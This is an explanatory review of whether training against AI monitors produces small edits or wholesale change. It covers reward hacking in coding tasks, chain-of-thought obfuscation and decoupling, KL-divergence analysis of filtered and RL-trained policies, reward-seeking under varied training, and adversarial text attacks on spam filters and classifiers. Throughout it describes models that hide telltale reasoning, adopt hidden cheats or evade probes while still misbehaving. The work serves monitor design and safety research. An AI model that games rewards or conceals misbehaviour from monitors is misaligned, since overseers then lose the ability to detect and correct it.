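# Does optimization pressure against a monitor favor small edits or wholesale change?

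## What does it mean to optimize against a monitor, and how is the size of a change measured?

A monitor is a person, rule, classifier or language model that reads an AI system's text, actions or internal states and flags misbehaviour. Developers use monitors to block harmful actions, select cases for human review and sometimes shape training. Optimization pressure against a monitor is any training or search that favours outputs the monitor does not flag. People usually apply this pressure to make a system behave better, and it can have that effect. It can also remove only the signs the monitor relied on and leave the misbehaviour in place, which researchers call obfuscation.

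Obfuscation might remove only a few telltale words from a system's output, or it might leave the system working in a completely different way. Knowing which is more common would help people decide what to monitor. But calling a change small or large requires first choosing a measure of distance, because the same change can be tiny on one measure and total on another.

### What monitors read, and how they err

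A monitor can read a system's text (its answers or written reasoning), its actions (commands, file edits and calls to other software) or its internal states (activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output). Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model against monitors of text and of activations. The text monitor was a judge, a much larger language model that gave each answer a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The activation monitor was a probe, a small classifier that gave a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set each monitor's threshold for flagging an answer so that the monitor would wrongly flag 5 percent of the innocent answers in a validation set.

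That 5 percent is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags. Recall is the share of misbehaving cases that it flags. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 80 of those and 45 of the 900 innocent runs. Its recall is 80 percent and its false-positive rate is 5 percent, but more than a third of its flags are false alarms. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Some researchers therefore multiply recall by the share of innocent cases left unflagged, a score that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls g-mean². The monitor in this example would score 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and one that flags everything would score zero.

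Much of the misbehaviour in this literature is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In the coding environment that Wong and colleagues built, an answer earned 3.0 points for passing the unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) and 0.5 for compiling. A loophole let an answer pass without solving the problem by redefining the function that ran the tests. The model they trained, Qwen3-4B, learned to use this loophole although no prompt or earlier training pointed to it. Their other two environments had softer flaws. A medical chat gave half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and a biography task rewarded detail, including invented facts.

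A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons a monitor might learn something from it. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, because the text serves as working memory. Models also tend to use that memory as people use language, and sometimes write outright that they are about to cheat. Neither reason guarantees that a model will write down the incriminating part of its reasoning. The need to write reasoning down is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's report that its model GPT-6 Astra can complete a greatly expanded set of tasks with no chain of thought.

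### Where the pressure comes from

The simplest kind of optimization pressure is a search over inputs, in which the monitor stays fixed and someone varies the text until the monitor's label changes. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) write this as the optimization problem of finding the closest text x′ to a text x that a classifier labels differently from x.

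A developer can also optimize against a monitor by sampling. In best-of-n selection, the model produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one the monitor rates least suspicious. The model's weights do not change, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution from the model's original one. A policy is a probability distribution over outputs for a given input. The base model is the policy before the training in question.

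Reinforcement learning with a penalty for flagged answers changes the policy by updating its weights. At each step of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, and flagged answers lost reward. Training then made answers that scored well relative to others for the same problem more probable, and those that scored poorly less probable. This update does not distinguish a correct solution from an unflagged hack if both score well.

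How much that matters depends on the pattern of the monitor's errors. Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time and made its errors at random. They estimated that hacking would get an average reward of 0.8 against it, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, even though some hacks get through. Real monitors do not err at random. If a monitor tends to miss one recognizable kind of hack, that kind keeps its full reward and training makes it more common. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the probe suppressed hacks less effectively than simulated monitors of equal or lower accuracy.

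Optimization pressure can also be unintentional. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning, even if the reward depends only on the answers.

### Four measures of change

Edit distance, in its standard form, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, counted in characters or words. For example, "tests pass" is two characters, or one word, away from "tests passed". Edit distance takes little computation, but it doesn't account for meaning. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence by adding one word, while a faithful translation keeps the meaning and replaces nearly every word. This is part of why Belinkov and Glass find it unclear how to measure distance between texts.

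Distance in likelihood depends on how probable the outputs are. For two policies the usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes out inside the objective for reinforcement learning. With π for the new policy, π₀ for the base model and y for an output, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

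where the sum runs over all outputs and the natural logarithm gives the answer in nats. Take a model with only two possible outputs, A and B. The base model produces each half the time, and the trained policy produces A 90 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Identical policies score zero. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so the direction matters, and studies do not all use the same one.

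Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn that a very small but well-aimed shift could change a policy's behaviour substantially while the KL divergence stays low. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection did in their experiments.

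Perplexity rates a single text. It measures how surprising the text is to a language model q, averaged over its N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln q(wᵢ) ),

where q(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word, given the words before it. If a model always gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, the text "A A" has a perplexity of 1.1, "A B" of 3.3 and "B B" of 10. Unnatural text scores high. The two likelihood measures can disagree: a policy that answered every question with one commonplace sentence would produce text of low perplexity and yet lie a long way from its base model in KL divergence.

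A change in behaviour or strategy is a change in what the system does, regardless of the accompanying text. Researchers measure it by sorting outputs into kinds and counting them. Wong and colleagues, for instance, classed a model as reward hacking once answers that used the loophole outnumbered the correct ones, or once its answers had degenerated. Any such count depends on how finely the researcher sorts, since two ways of overwriting a test could count as one strategy or two.

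The last measure is change in the link between what a model writes and what it does. This link matters because, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, monitoring of reasoning would stop working if a system's thoughts diverged from its actions. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes the idea with an ideal monitor, which reads the prompt and the chain of thought, then computes the probability of misbehaviour by averaging over the actions that this particular policy would take next. Decoupling occurs when the policy acts the same way whatever the chain of thought contains, so that even the ideal monitor does no better than one that has seen only the prompt.

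Decoupling is narrower than unfaithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning from whether it matches the final output, and decoupling concerns the second. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports decoupling in models trained on a flawed reward. These models hacked at least 59 percent of the time on coding tasks and at least 93 percent on the others, while their reasoning either described compliance with the task or collapsed into short, uninformative phrases. G-mean² was at most 0.34 for every combination of model and task. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised it by only about 0.1 on average, as one would expect if the text contained little for any monitor to detect.

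Activation probes can fail in their own way, which requires a separate measure. Wong and colleagues compare the probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score on the base model's, and call the difference representation drift. A lower score on the trained model means that its internal states have moved away from what the probe detects, even where the words would look the same to a reader.

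### One dropped sentence on all four measures

In an invented example, a coding agent is asked to repair a program that reads dates. In 30 of 100 runs, it changes the test instead. In 24 of those 30, its reasoning contains the sentence "I will change the test so that it expects the wrong date." A monitor flags reasoning that contains such an announcement, so the monitor's recall is 80 percent. After training that penalizes flagged runs, the sentence never appears, but the agent still changes the test in 30 of 100 runs.

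The edit is small. Twelve words have gone from a chain of thought of perhaps 400, or 3 percent.

The text is also likely under the base model, which already left the sentence out in one in five of the runs where it altered the test. A policy that always leaves it out but is otherwise the same is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, from the base model on those runs. By comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 samples in Gao and colleagues' work came to about 6 nats. Perplexity barely changes because the remaining text is ordinary reasoning of a sort the base model already produced, so a filter for strange text would find nothing.

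Behaviour has not changed, so a monitor that compared the test file before and after each run would catch all 30 cases, as it would have before training.

Before training, a reader who saw the sentence could be certain that the agent would alter the test, and a reader who did not see it could put the chance at 6 in 76, about 8 percent. After training, no run contains the sentence. If the rest of the reasoning holds no other clue, the chance is 30 percent in every run, and reading the reasoning no longer helps the monitor predict which runs will cheat.

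But if the agent began to reason in French and still announced each alteration, the edit distance would be enormous, but the link would stay intact for anyone who reads French. If it instead left the test alone and wrote code that recognized the test's one input and returned the expected answer, changing a few characters might amount to a new strategy.

### Two expectations

Optimizing against a monitor may produce the smallest change that passes. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, and most models occasionally leave out a sentence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer evidence of a general tendency towards small changes. They trained models on mathematics, chemistry questions, tool use and a robot task, rewarding only success and adding no explicit penalty for moving away from the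 base model. Reinforcement learning performed as well as training on fixed example answers while moving less from the base model in KL divergence. They also showed that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the policy closest to the base model in KL divergence among those that solve the task. None of the tasks involved a monitor, and a small KL divergence need not mean a small change in behaviour.

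The other expectation is that optimization pushes a policy toward outputs unlike any the monitor has seen. People build monitors from examples and descriptions of known misbehaviour, so a good monitor should catch a near variant of a flagged output and is most likely to fail on unfamiliar text or an unfamiliar strategy. Korbak and colleagues add that training on outcomes alone does little to keep a model legible, and cite earlier experiments in which language models drifted away from readable English. A policy that learns from its own outputs can also eventually move far from its starting point, because each step begins from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

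The expectations of small edits and of wholesale change can both hold if a monitor catches everything close to the original behaviour, because the smallest change that passes is then a large one. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how often the base model already produces something that the monitor would let through.

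## How far must a policy move before the monitor stops flagging it?

Under simple assumptions, an exact relation links how often the base model already gets past a monitor to how far training has to move it. It comes from working out the best policy for a developer who wants high reward, few flags, and little change from the base model.

### The best policy under a penalty

Let R(y) be the reward for an output y. Let M(y) be the monitor's score, which could be 1 for a flagged output and 0 for any other, or a graded rating of suspicion. The developer maximizes

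expected R(y) − λ · expected M(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where λ is the price of suspicion and β the price of distance from the base model π₀. For a given prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( (R(y) − λM(y)) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To check this, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives R(y) − λM(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the developer's objective turns it into

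β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy does better than π*. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for a reward of 0 or 1 with no monitor.

The best policy is the base model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its score, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. Two outputs with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, and an output that the base model never produces stays at zero probability, whatever its score.

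Suppose that 1,000 outputs from a coding model include 200 honest solutions that pass the tests, 300 open cheats that pass, 10 hidden cheats that pass and 490 failures. The monitor misses 5 percent of the open cheats, or 15, and flags the rest. It never flags hidden cheats and, for simplicity, never flags honest work or failures. A pass earns 1 point, a flag deducts 1 point (λ = 1), and β is 0.25. Each unflagged pass becomes e⁴, or about 55, times more likely relative to a failure, and flagged cheats fall from 28.5 percent of outputs to 2 percent. If the developer cuts λ to 0.25, flagged cheats instead rise slightly, to 31 percent, because the reward for passing outweighs the penalty.

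How far the policy moves also depends on whether the monitor M gives a yes-or-no flag or a graded score. With a flag, an output that barely escapes detection is penalized no more than one that looks entirely innocent, so training doesn't push the policy past the threshold. A graded score keeps pushing the policy toward less suspicious outputs even after their scores fall below the threshold.

### Keeping only what passes

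As β shrinks, the tilt toward high-scoring outputs grows stronger until only the top-scoring ones remain. A developer can get the same result directly by sampling from the base model and discarding every output that fails or is flagged, and can apply the same filter to chains of thought.

Call the acceptable outputs S, and write π₀(S) for the probability that the base model produces one of them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that for any policy q that produces only outputs in S,

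KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ within S) − ln π₀(S).

Here "π₀ within S" is the base model's distribution over acceptable outputs, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term on the right is zero if q equals that distribution and positive otherwise. The minimum distance is therefore −ln π₀(S), and only the filtered base model achieves it. Their proof covers any pass-or-fail reward, so not being flagged by the monitor can be one of the conditions for passing.

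The table applies this to the coding example and to a harder task on which the base model almost never finds an honest solution.

| Kind of output | Ordinary task, per 1,000 | Left after filtering | Share | Hard task, per 1,000 | Left after filtering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | 200 | 200 | 89% | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| Open cheat | 300 | 15 | 7% | 300 | 15 | 58% |
| Hidden cheat | 10 | 10 | 4% | 10 | 10 | 38% |
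| Failure | 490 | 0 | 0% | 689 | 0 | 0% |
| Least KL | | | 1.49 nats | | | 3.65 nats |

With the same monitor and filter, cheating falls from 31 percent of outputs to 11 percent on the ordinary task but rises from 31 percent to 96 percent on the hard one. The monitor flags nothing afterwards in either case, so a developer who looked only at the flag count could not tell the two results apart.

The open cheats that the monitor misses closely resemble those it catches, perhaps with a telltale sentence left out, while the hidden cheats are a different kind of output. On the hard task, the filtered policy uses both. Suppose the developer improves the monitor until it misses no open cheats. On the hard task, only 11 outputs in 1,000 then pass, the minimum distance rises to 4.51 nats, and 91 percent of the passing outputs are hidden cheats. On the ordinary task, the same improvement gives 95 percent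 honest work at 1.56 nats. A better monitor always forces the policy to move at least as far, but whether the policy moves toward honesty depends on how many honest solutions the base model produces.

The distance doesn't show how often the policy cheats afterward, because it depends only on the total share of outputs the monitor doesn't flag. A base model with 225 hidden cheats per 1,000 outputs and no other unflagged outputs would also need to move 1.49 nats, and it would end up cheating every time.

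The example assumes that the monitor misses the same 15 cheats every time. If its misses were random, it would catch 95 percent of them on a second reading, and a policy that had to pass every time could not rely on them. The distances are also totals for whole outputs. Spread over 400 words, 3.65 nats is less than 0.01 nats per word, so a study that averages over words will report a far smaller figure for the same change.

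### Picking the best of n samples

Best-of-n selection has a distance formula of its own. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n samples lands near u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning samples gives

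KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 32 this is 3.47 − 0.97, or about 2.5 nats. Doubling n adds at most about 0.7 nats, so even selecting among a thousand samples stays fairly close to the base model.

The formula assumes that no two outputs tie, and it overstates the distance when some do. In the coding example, outputs tie often because each is either acceptable or not. Suppose a developer draws batches of 32 and breaks ties at random. On the ordinary task, nearly every batch contains an acceptable output, and the selected outputs lie 1.49 nats from the base model. On the hard task, 43 percent of batches contain no acceptable output, and the distance is only 1.4 nats. Getting an acceptable output 99 percent of the time on the hard task would take 175 samples per problem.

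### *RL's Razor*

Filtering and best-of-n selection can only return text that the base model wrote. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could in principle end up far from the nearest acceptable policy. The main evidence that it tends to stay close comes from *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues' study of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task.

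The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry and tool-use tasks, and trained OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can with a robot. For reinforcement learning, they used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on fixed example answers, which for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and were filtered for correctness. They trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared the ones with the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping existing abilities. At the same level of skill on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while fine-tuned models lost a good deal, most sharply in mathematics.

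To find out what predicted the loss, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task that they could run hundreds of times. A small network was given a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a 4. Many different policies were therefore perfectly accurate. Forgetting, measured on pictures of clothing, followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, whichever method had trained the network. The curve accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while measures of how much the weights had changed had an R² of 0.58 or below. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

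These fits use KL(π₀ ‖ π), which averages over the base model's outputs, while the theoretical result concerns KL(π ‖ π₀), which averages over the new policy's outputs. The choice made little difference in the toy task, where KL(π ‖ π₀) had an R² of 0.93, but it makes a large difference when training eliminates a kind of output. Suppose training on the ordinary coding task reduces unacceptable outputs from 77.5 percent to 1 percent without changing the relative proportions of outputs within the acceptable and unacceptable groups. KL(π ‖ π₀) is then 1.42 nats and KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 3.04. If unacceptable outputs fall to 0.1 percent, KL(π ‖ π₀) rises only to 1.48, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) rises to 4.82. KL(π₀ ‖ π) would be infinite for a policy that never produced a flagged output.

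None of this involved a monitor, but one measurement is relevant to monitors of internal states. The researchers compared how each model's activations represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities did not change. The score was 0.94 for reinforcement learning and 0.56 for fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning score is mildly encouraging for continuing to use a probe built on the base model, but a model would learn to evade the probe on text other than Wikipedia paragraphs.

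The theoretical argument treats training as two alternating steps. The first finds the distribution closest to the current policy that succeeds every time, which is the current policy with its failures filtered out. The second fits the network to this distribution. The proof that repeating these steps converges to the nearest successful policy assumes that each fit is almost exact and that the policies form a mathematically convenient family. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family.

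### Why training on a model's own outputs keeps it close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways. It trains on the model's own samples (on-policy data), learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and often includes a KL penalty. Researchers have disagreed about which of these differences matters.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four algorithms to test separately the effects of using the model's own samples and using wrong answers. One algorithm learned only from correct answers sampled from the model, and it behaved much like full reinforcement learning. Another learned from both right and wrong answers that came from outside the model, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results count against Lai and colleagues' explanation that the advantage comes from learning from wrong answers.

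Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the KL penalty. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game, with and without the penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned instruction following. A monitored policy may therefore stay close to its base model even without a KL penalty, and when the penalty is used, it may not be the reason the policy stays close.

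One of their comparisons fits poorly with the simplest reading of *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned models on correct answers that the initial model had written. Those answers are samples from the base model filtered for correctness, which is the nearest successful policy. Yet for a similar gain on the new task, these models forgot significantly more than models trained by reinforcement learning, probably because repeated training on a fixed set of samples pushes a model past the distribution the samples came from. Drawing fresh samples at the start of each epoch, or pass through the training data, reduced forgetting substantially. Training toward the nearest successful policy is therefore not enough to limit forgetting unless training also stops once the model reaches it.

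Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh samples with a simulation in which a policy is a curve with one or two peaks. Fine-tuning in effect minimizes KL(target ‖ policy), which penalizes a policy for leaving any part of the target uncovered. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(policy ‖ target), which penalizes it for putting probability outside the target. When the policy had one peak, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the old behaviour and fine-tuning lost 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the policy had two peaks, reinforcement learning moved one to the new target and left the other largely intact, while fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the old behaviour.

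If language models resemble the two-peak case, as Chen and colleagues think, training against a monitor could reshape how a model handles one kind of task without changing the rest of its behaviour. A developer who checked unrelated benchmarks for side effects would then find none.

### Rare strategies and long runs

The tilt formula describes where training would end with unlimited samples, but real training reinforces only what the model produces. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the model wrote 256 answers per step, so a hidden cheat that makes up 1 percent of outputs would appear in more than nine steps out of ten. A strategy with a probability of one in a million has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing at least once in 200 steps, and until it appears, its high score has no effect on training.

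Common outputs also have an advantage over rare ones that score just as well. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examine how the starting policy shapes what reinforcement learning produces, include what Geodesic calls rich-get-richer dynamics. The hard coding task can illustrate this if each kind of output is a single action with its own adjustable weight, and training uses small gradient steps instead of the near-exact fits that the convergence proof requires. The logarithm of each successful action's weight then grows in proportion to how often the policy already takes that action. By the time 99 percent of outputs pass, missed open cheats make up about 95 percent of the total and hidden cheats about 4 percent, compared with 58 and 38 percent under the filter. This favours small edits wherever near variants of the old behaviour get past the monitor more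 often than new strategies do, and it would favour the new strategy if the numbers were reversed.

But a cheat that is rare under the base model can become more common during training. Suppose the cheat requires the model to read the grading script and then exploit a flaw in it. The base model reads the script once in 1,000 runs, and exploits the flaw in one of every 1,000 runs in which it has read the script, so the full sequence has a probability of one in a million. If reading the script also improves honest scores, training will make it routine, and the exploit will then appear about once in 1,000 runs, which is often enough for training to find it.

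A long run can also go far without taking a large step. Suppose each step on the hard task multiplies the odds of an acceptable output by 1.28. No step moves the policy more than 0.008 nats from the policy before it, and the divergences of 40 steps sum to only about 0.12 nats. Yet after 40 steps the policy produces an acceptable output 99.8 percent of the time and is 3.6 nats from the base model. Unlike distance on a map, KL divergence from start to finish can exceed the sum of the divergences of the steps. A developer who wants to limit the total change therefore needs a penalty measured from the base model, because limiting the change at each step does not limit the total.

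That total can also mislead because it is usually an average over prompts. A policy could match the base model on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and, on the last one, always produce a hidden cheat that the base model produced 1 percent of the time. The divergence would be 4.6 nats on that prompt but 0.0046 on average. A policy that instead opened every answer with a stock phrase the base model used 1 percent of the time would average 4.6 nats, a thousand times more, although its behavior would be otherwise unchanged. KL divergence also doesn't determine how good the outputs are, so researchers have to measure how true reward changes with divergence. If a reward's errors have heavy tails, meaning that rare outputs get enormous undeserved scores, a policy can reach a very high score with a tiny divergence.

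### Varied training and general strategies

The calculations so far cover one task at a time, but developers train models on many. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some model traits become more common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely. The post loosely defines reward-seeking as habitually reasoning about how to get reward and acting on it.

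Training in varied environments could favour a strategy that works in all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 samples. In each environment, the model uses a local trick, which works only there, in 1 percent of samples and a general strategy in 0.1 percent. With a single environment, training reinforces the local trick 100 times and the general strategy 10 times. With the samples split evenly across 100 environments, each with its own trick, training reinforces each trick once and the general strategy still 10 times, provided that practice in one environment carries over to the others.

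The toy model in *Physics of RL* tracks how often reward-seeking occurs, how well it performs compared with ordinary skill at the task, how fast each improves with practice, and how much of the improvement transfers. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over when there were more environments. The minimum starting frequency for takeover, plotted against the number of environments on logarithmic scales, was close to a straight line. This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The post presents it as a hypothesis to test.

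If the hypothesis holds, it applies fairly directly to monitors. Varied training against monitors would favour a larger change in strategy, working out what the monitor checks and avoiding it, because this helps in every environment. That would be true even if the base model rarely used this strategy. Training in a single environment would instead favour a local edit, such as leaving out one telltale sentence, which helps only where a monitor looks for that sentence.

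Evidence that real training produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader and another authority want different things. The test then compares which side the model takes at different stages of training. They found that reinforcement learning moved models toward the grader. The blogger vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

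## What do adversarial examples in text show?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. In text, people usually start from a passage that a classifier or monitor labels correctly and search for a version that it mislabels. Researchers have worked on this problem for two decades, far longer than they have trained language models against monitors, and most published examples are small edits. Whether this is evidence about optimization in general depends on why the edits are small.

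### How small changes became the standard

The focus on small changes comes largely from work on images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace it to a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, who took pictures that an image classifier labelled correctly and altered the pixels so slightly that a person could not usually see the difference. The classifier gave the new pictures different labels. Later papers turned this into a standard problem. Given an image x with the correct label y, find the change δ that

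maximizes L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε.

Here L is the classifier's loss, which grows as its answer gets worse, and ε is the researcher's chosen limit on the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ. That size can be, for example, the largest change to any one pixel (p = ∞) or the number of pixels changed (p = 0).

Limiting the size of the change makes attacks easier to evaluate. To judge whether an attack succeeded, a researcher has to know the right label for the altered image. If the change is tiny, the right label must be the same as before, so nobody has to look at the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the bounded task as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could list well over fifty papers that followed its rules. But even for images, the measure of size matches human perception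 poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it changes so many pixel values that it counts as a large perturbation.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never indistinguishable, so anyone who has both versions can see the edit. In an image, by contrast, a slightly brighter pixel can go unnoticed. Researchers who moved from images to text therefore needed another definition of a small edit, and most settled on changing few words while keeping the meaning and the grammar.

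### The cheapest message that passes

Spam researchers had already stated the problem in a more general form. In the version that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, set out, c(x) is 1 if a filter flags the message x and 0 if it doesn't, and a(x) is what it costs the spammer to send x instead of the message they would ideally send. The spammer looks for a message that achieves

min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0.

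For the cost, Lowd and Meek used a weighted sum,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − x*ᵢ|,

where x* is the ideal message, xᵢ records whether word i is present, and aᵢ is the price of adding or removing that word. Removing the name of the product might cost a great deal and removing an adjective very little. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is the number of words added or removed, a relative of edit distance that ignores word order.

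The preference for small changes comes entirely from the cost function a(x). Lowd and Meek note that if a(x) is the same for every message, then every unflagged message is optimal, and the spammer can send any legitimate email. Real spammers don't do this because those emails wouldn't sell their product.

The search algorithm shows the same dependence, because it reaches a small edit only by continuing to reduce the number of changes. It starts with a legitimate email that passes the filter but has nothing to do with the spam, so a spammer who stopped there would be left with a wholesale change. It then works back towards the spam by undoing one change at a time, or by replacing two changes with one, and keeps each step that still passes the filter. For filters that add up a weight for each word, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

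Lowd and Meek measured how many word changes it took to disguise spam from two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, each set to flag 10 percent of legitimate mail. Against a maximum entropy filter, the median was 10 to 12 changes, depending on which list of words the spammer could draw on, and the worst case was 72. Against a naive Bayes filter, the median was 23 to 34 and the worst case was 761. These figures exclude the runs in which the search could not find any word that affected the verdict (28 percent for the maximum entropy filter and 16 percent for naive Bayes).

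The two filters differed because the maximum entropy filter gave more words a large weight. A message that scores 6 points above the threshold needs two changes to pass if each lowers the score by 3 points, but twenty if each lowers it by 0.3. How far a text has to move therefore depends on how the monitor distributes weight across words, even when the searcher and the cost function stay the same. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended this work to a much wider class of classifiers, showing that a searcher can find an evasion that nearly minimizes the cost function without mapping the whole boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs.

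### Swapping words while keeping the meaning

The typical text attack of the late 2010s swapped words for synonyms. In one common version, the search ranks the words in a passage by how much the classifier's output depends on them, replaces the most important one with a near-synonym, and continues down the list until the label changes. The replacements must also follow rules meant to preserve the passage's meaning. Without these rules, the easiest way to get a bad review classified as good would be to replace it with a good review. The task reward plays the same role in training.

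Morris and colleagues sorted such rules into four kinds. An edit may have to preserve the meaning, avoid new grammatical errors, overlap closely with the original in its characters or words, or leave the text looking unaltered to a reader. Only the overlap rule limits edit distance. Which rules matter depends on what the attacker wants. A plagiarist trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs good grammar, while readers of a pirated document know it has been altered and don't mind.

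Human judges rated how well two well-known attacks, TextFooler and a genetic algorithm, preserved the meaning of the original text. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed that the meaning had survived, TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the genetic algorithm's. Judges shown a mixture of real sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler classified 69 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

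The researchers then tightened TextFooler's rules to match human judgement. They raised the required similarity between swapped words, and between whole sentences, to levels at which judges on average agreed that the meaning had survived. They also rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker caught. On five datasets, the attack had fooled classifiers built on the language model BERT on 85–95 percent of texts. Under the tighter rules, it fooled them on 5–15 percent. Judges' accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 59 percent.

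Most of the attacks that no longer succeeded under the stricter rules had relied on words that readers do not accept as synonyms. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the stricter requirement for swapped words, the success rate rose back to between 53 and 87 percent. A more extensive search made little difference. On film reviews, a genetic search that made about 4,400 queries per text succeeded 12.0 percent of the time under the strict rules, compared with 10.6 percent for a simpler search that made 27 queries.

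Few word swaps both got past these classifiers and kept the meaning. When swaps fail, the smallest change that passes is a larger one, such as rewriting the whole sentence, and Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would resist careful paraphrase. But a success rate of 5 to 15 percent could still matter in training. In the hard coding task of the previous section, the monitor missed only 5 percent of open cheats, yet those missed cheats made up 58 percent of the outputs left after filtering. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because an attack's success rate is the share of texts for which a search found a working swap, while a monitor's miss rate is measured without any such search.

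### What readers notice

The algorithms may simply have produced bad writing. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews. The workers saw the classifier's output after every change and had to try at least 15 rounds of changes on each review. They flipped the label in 86 percent of cases when they could ignore meaning and grammar, compared with 49 percent when they had to preserve both.

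Other people then rated the edited reviews, and they saw the original sentiment in only 58 percent of those that had flipped the classifier's label. So roughly 28 percent of all attempts fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment readers saw.

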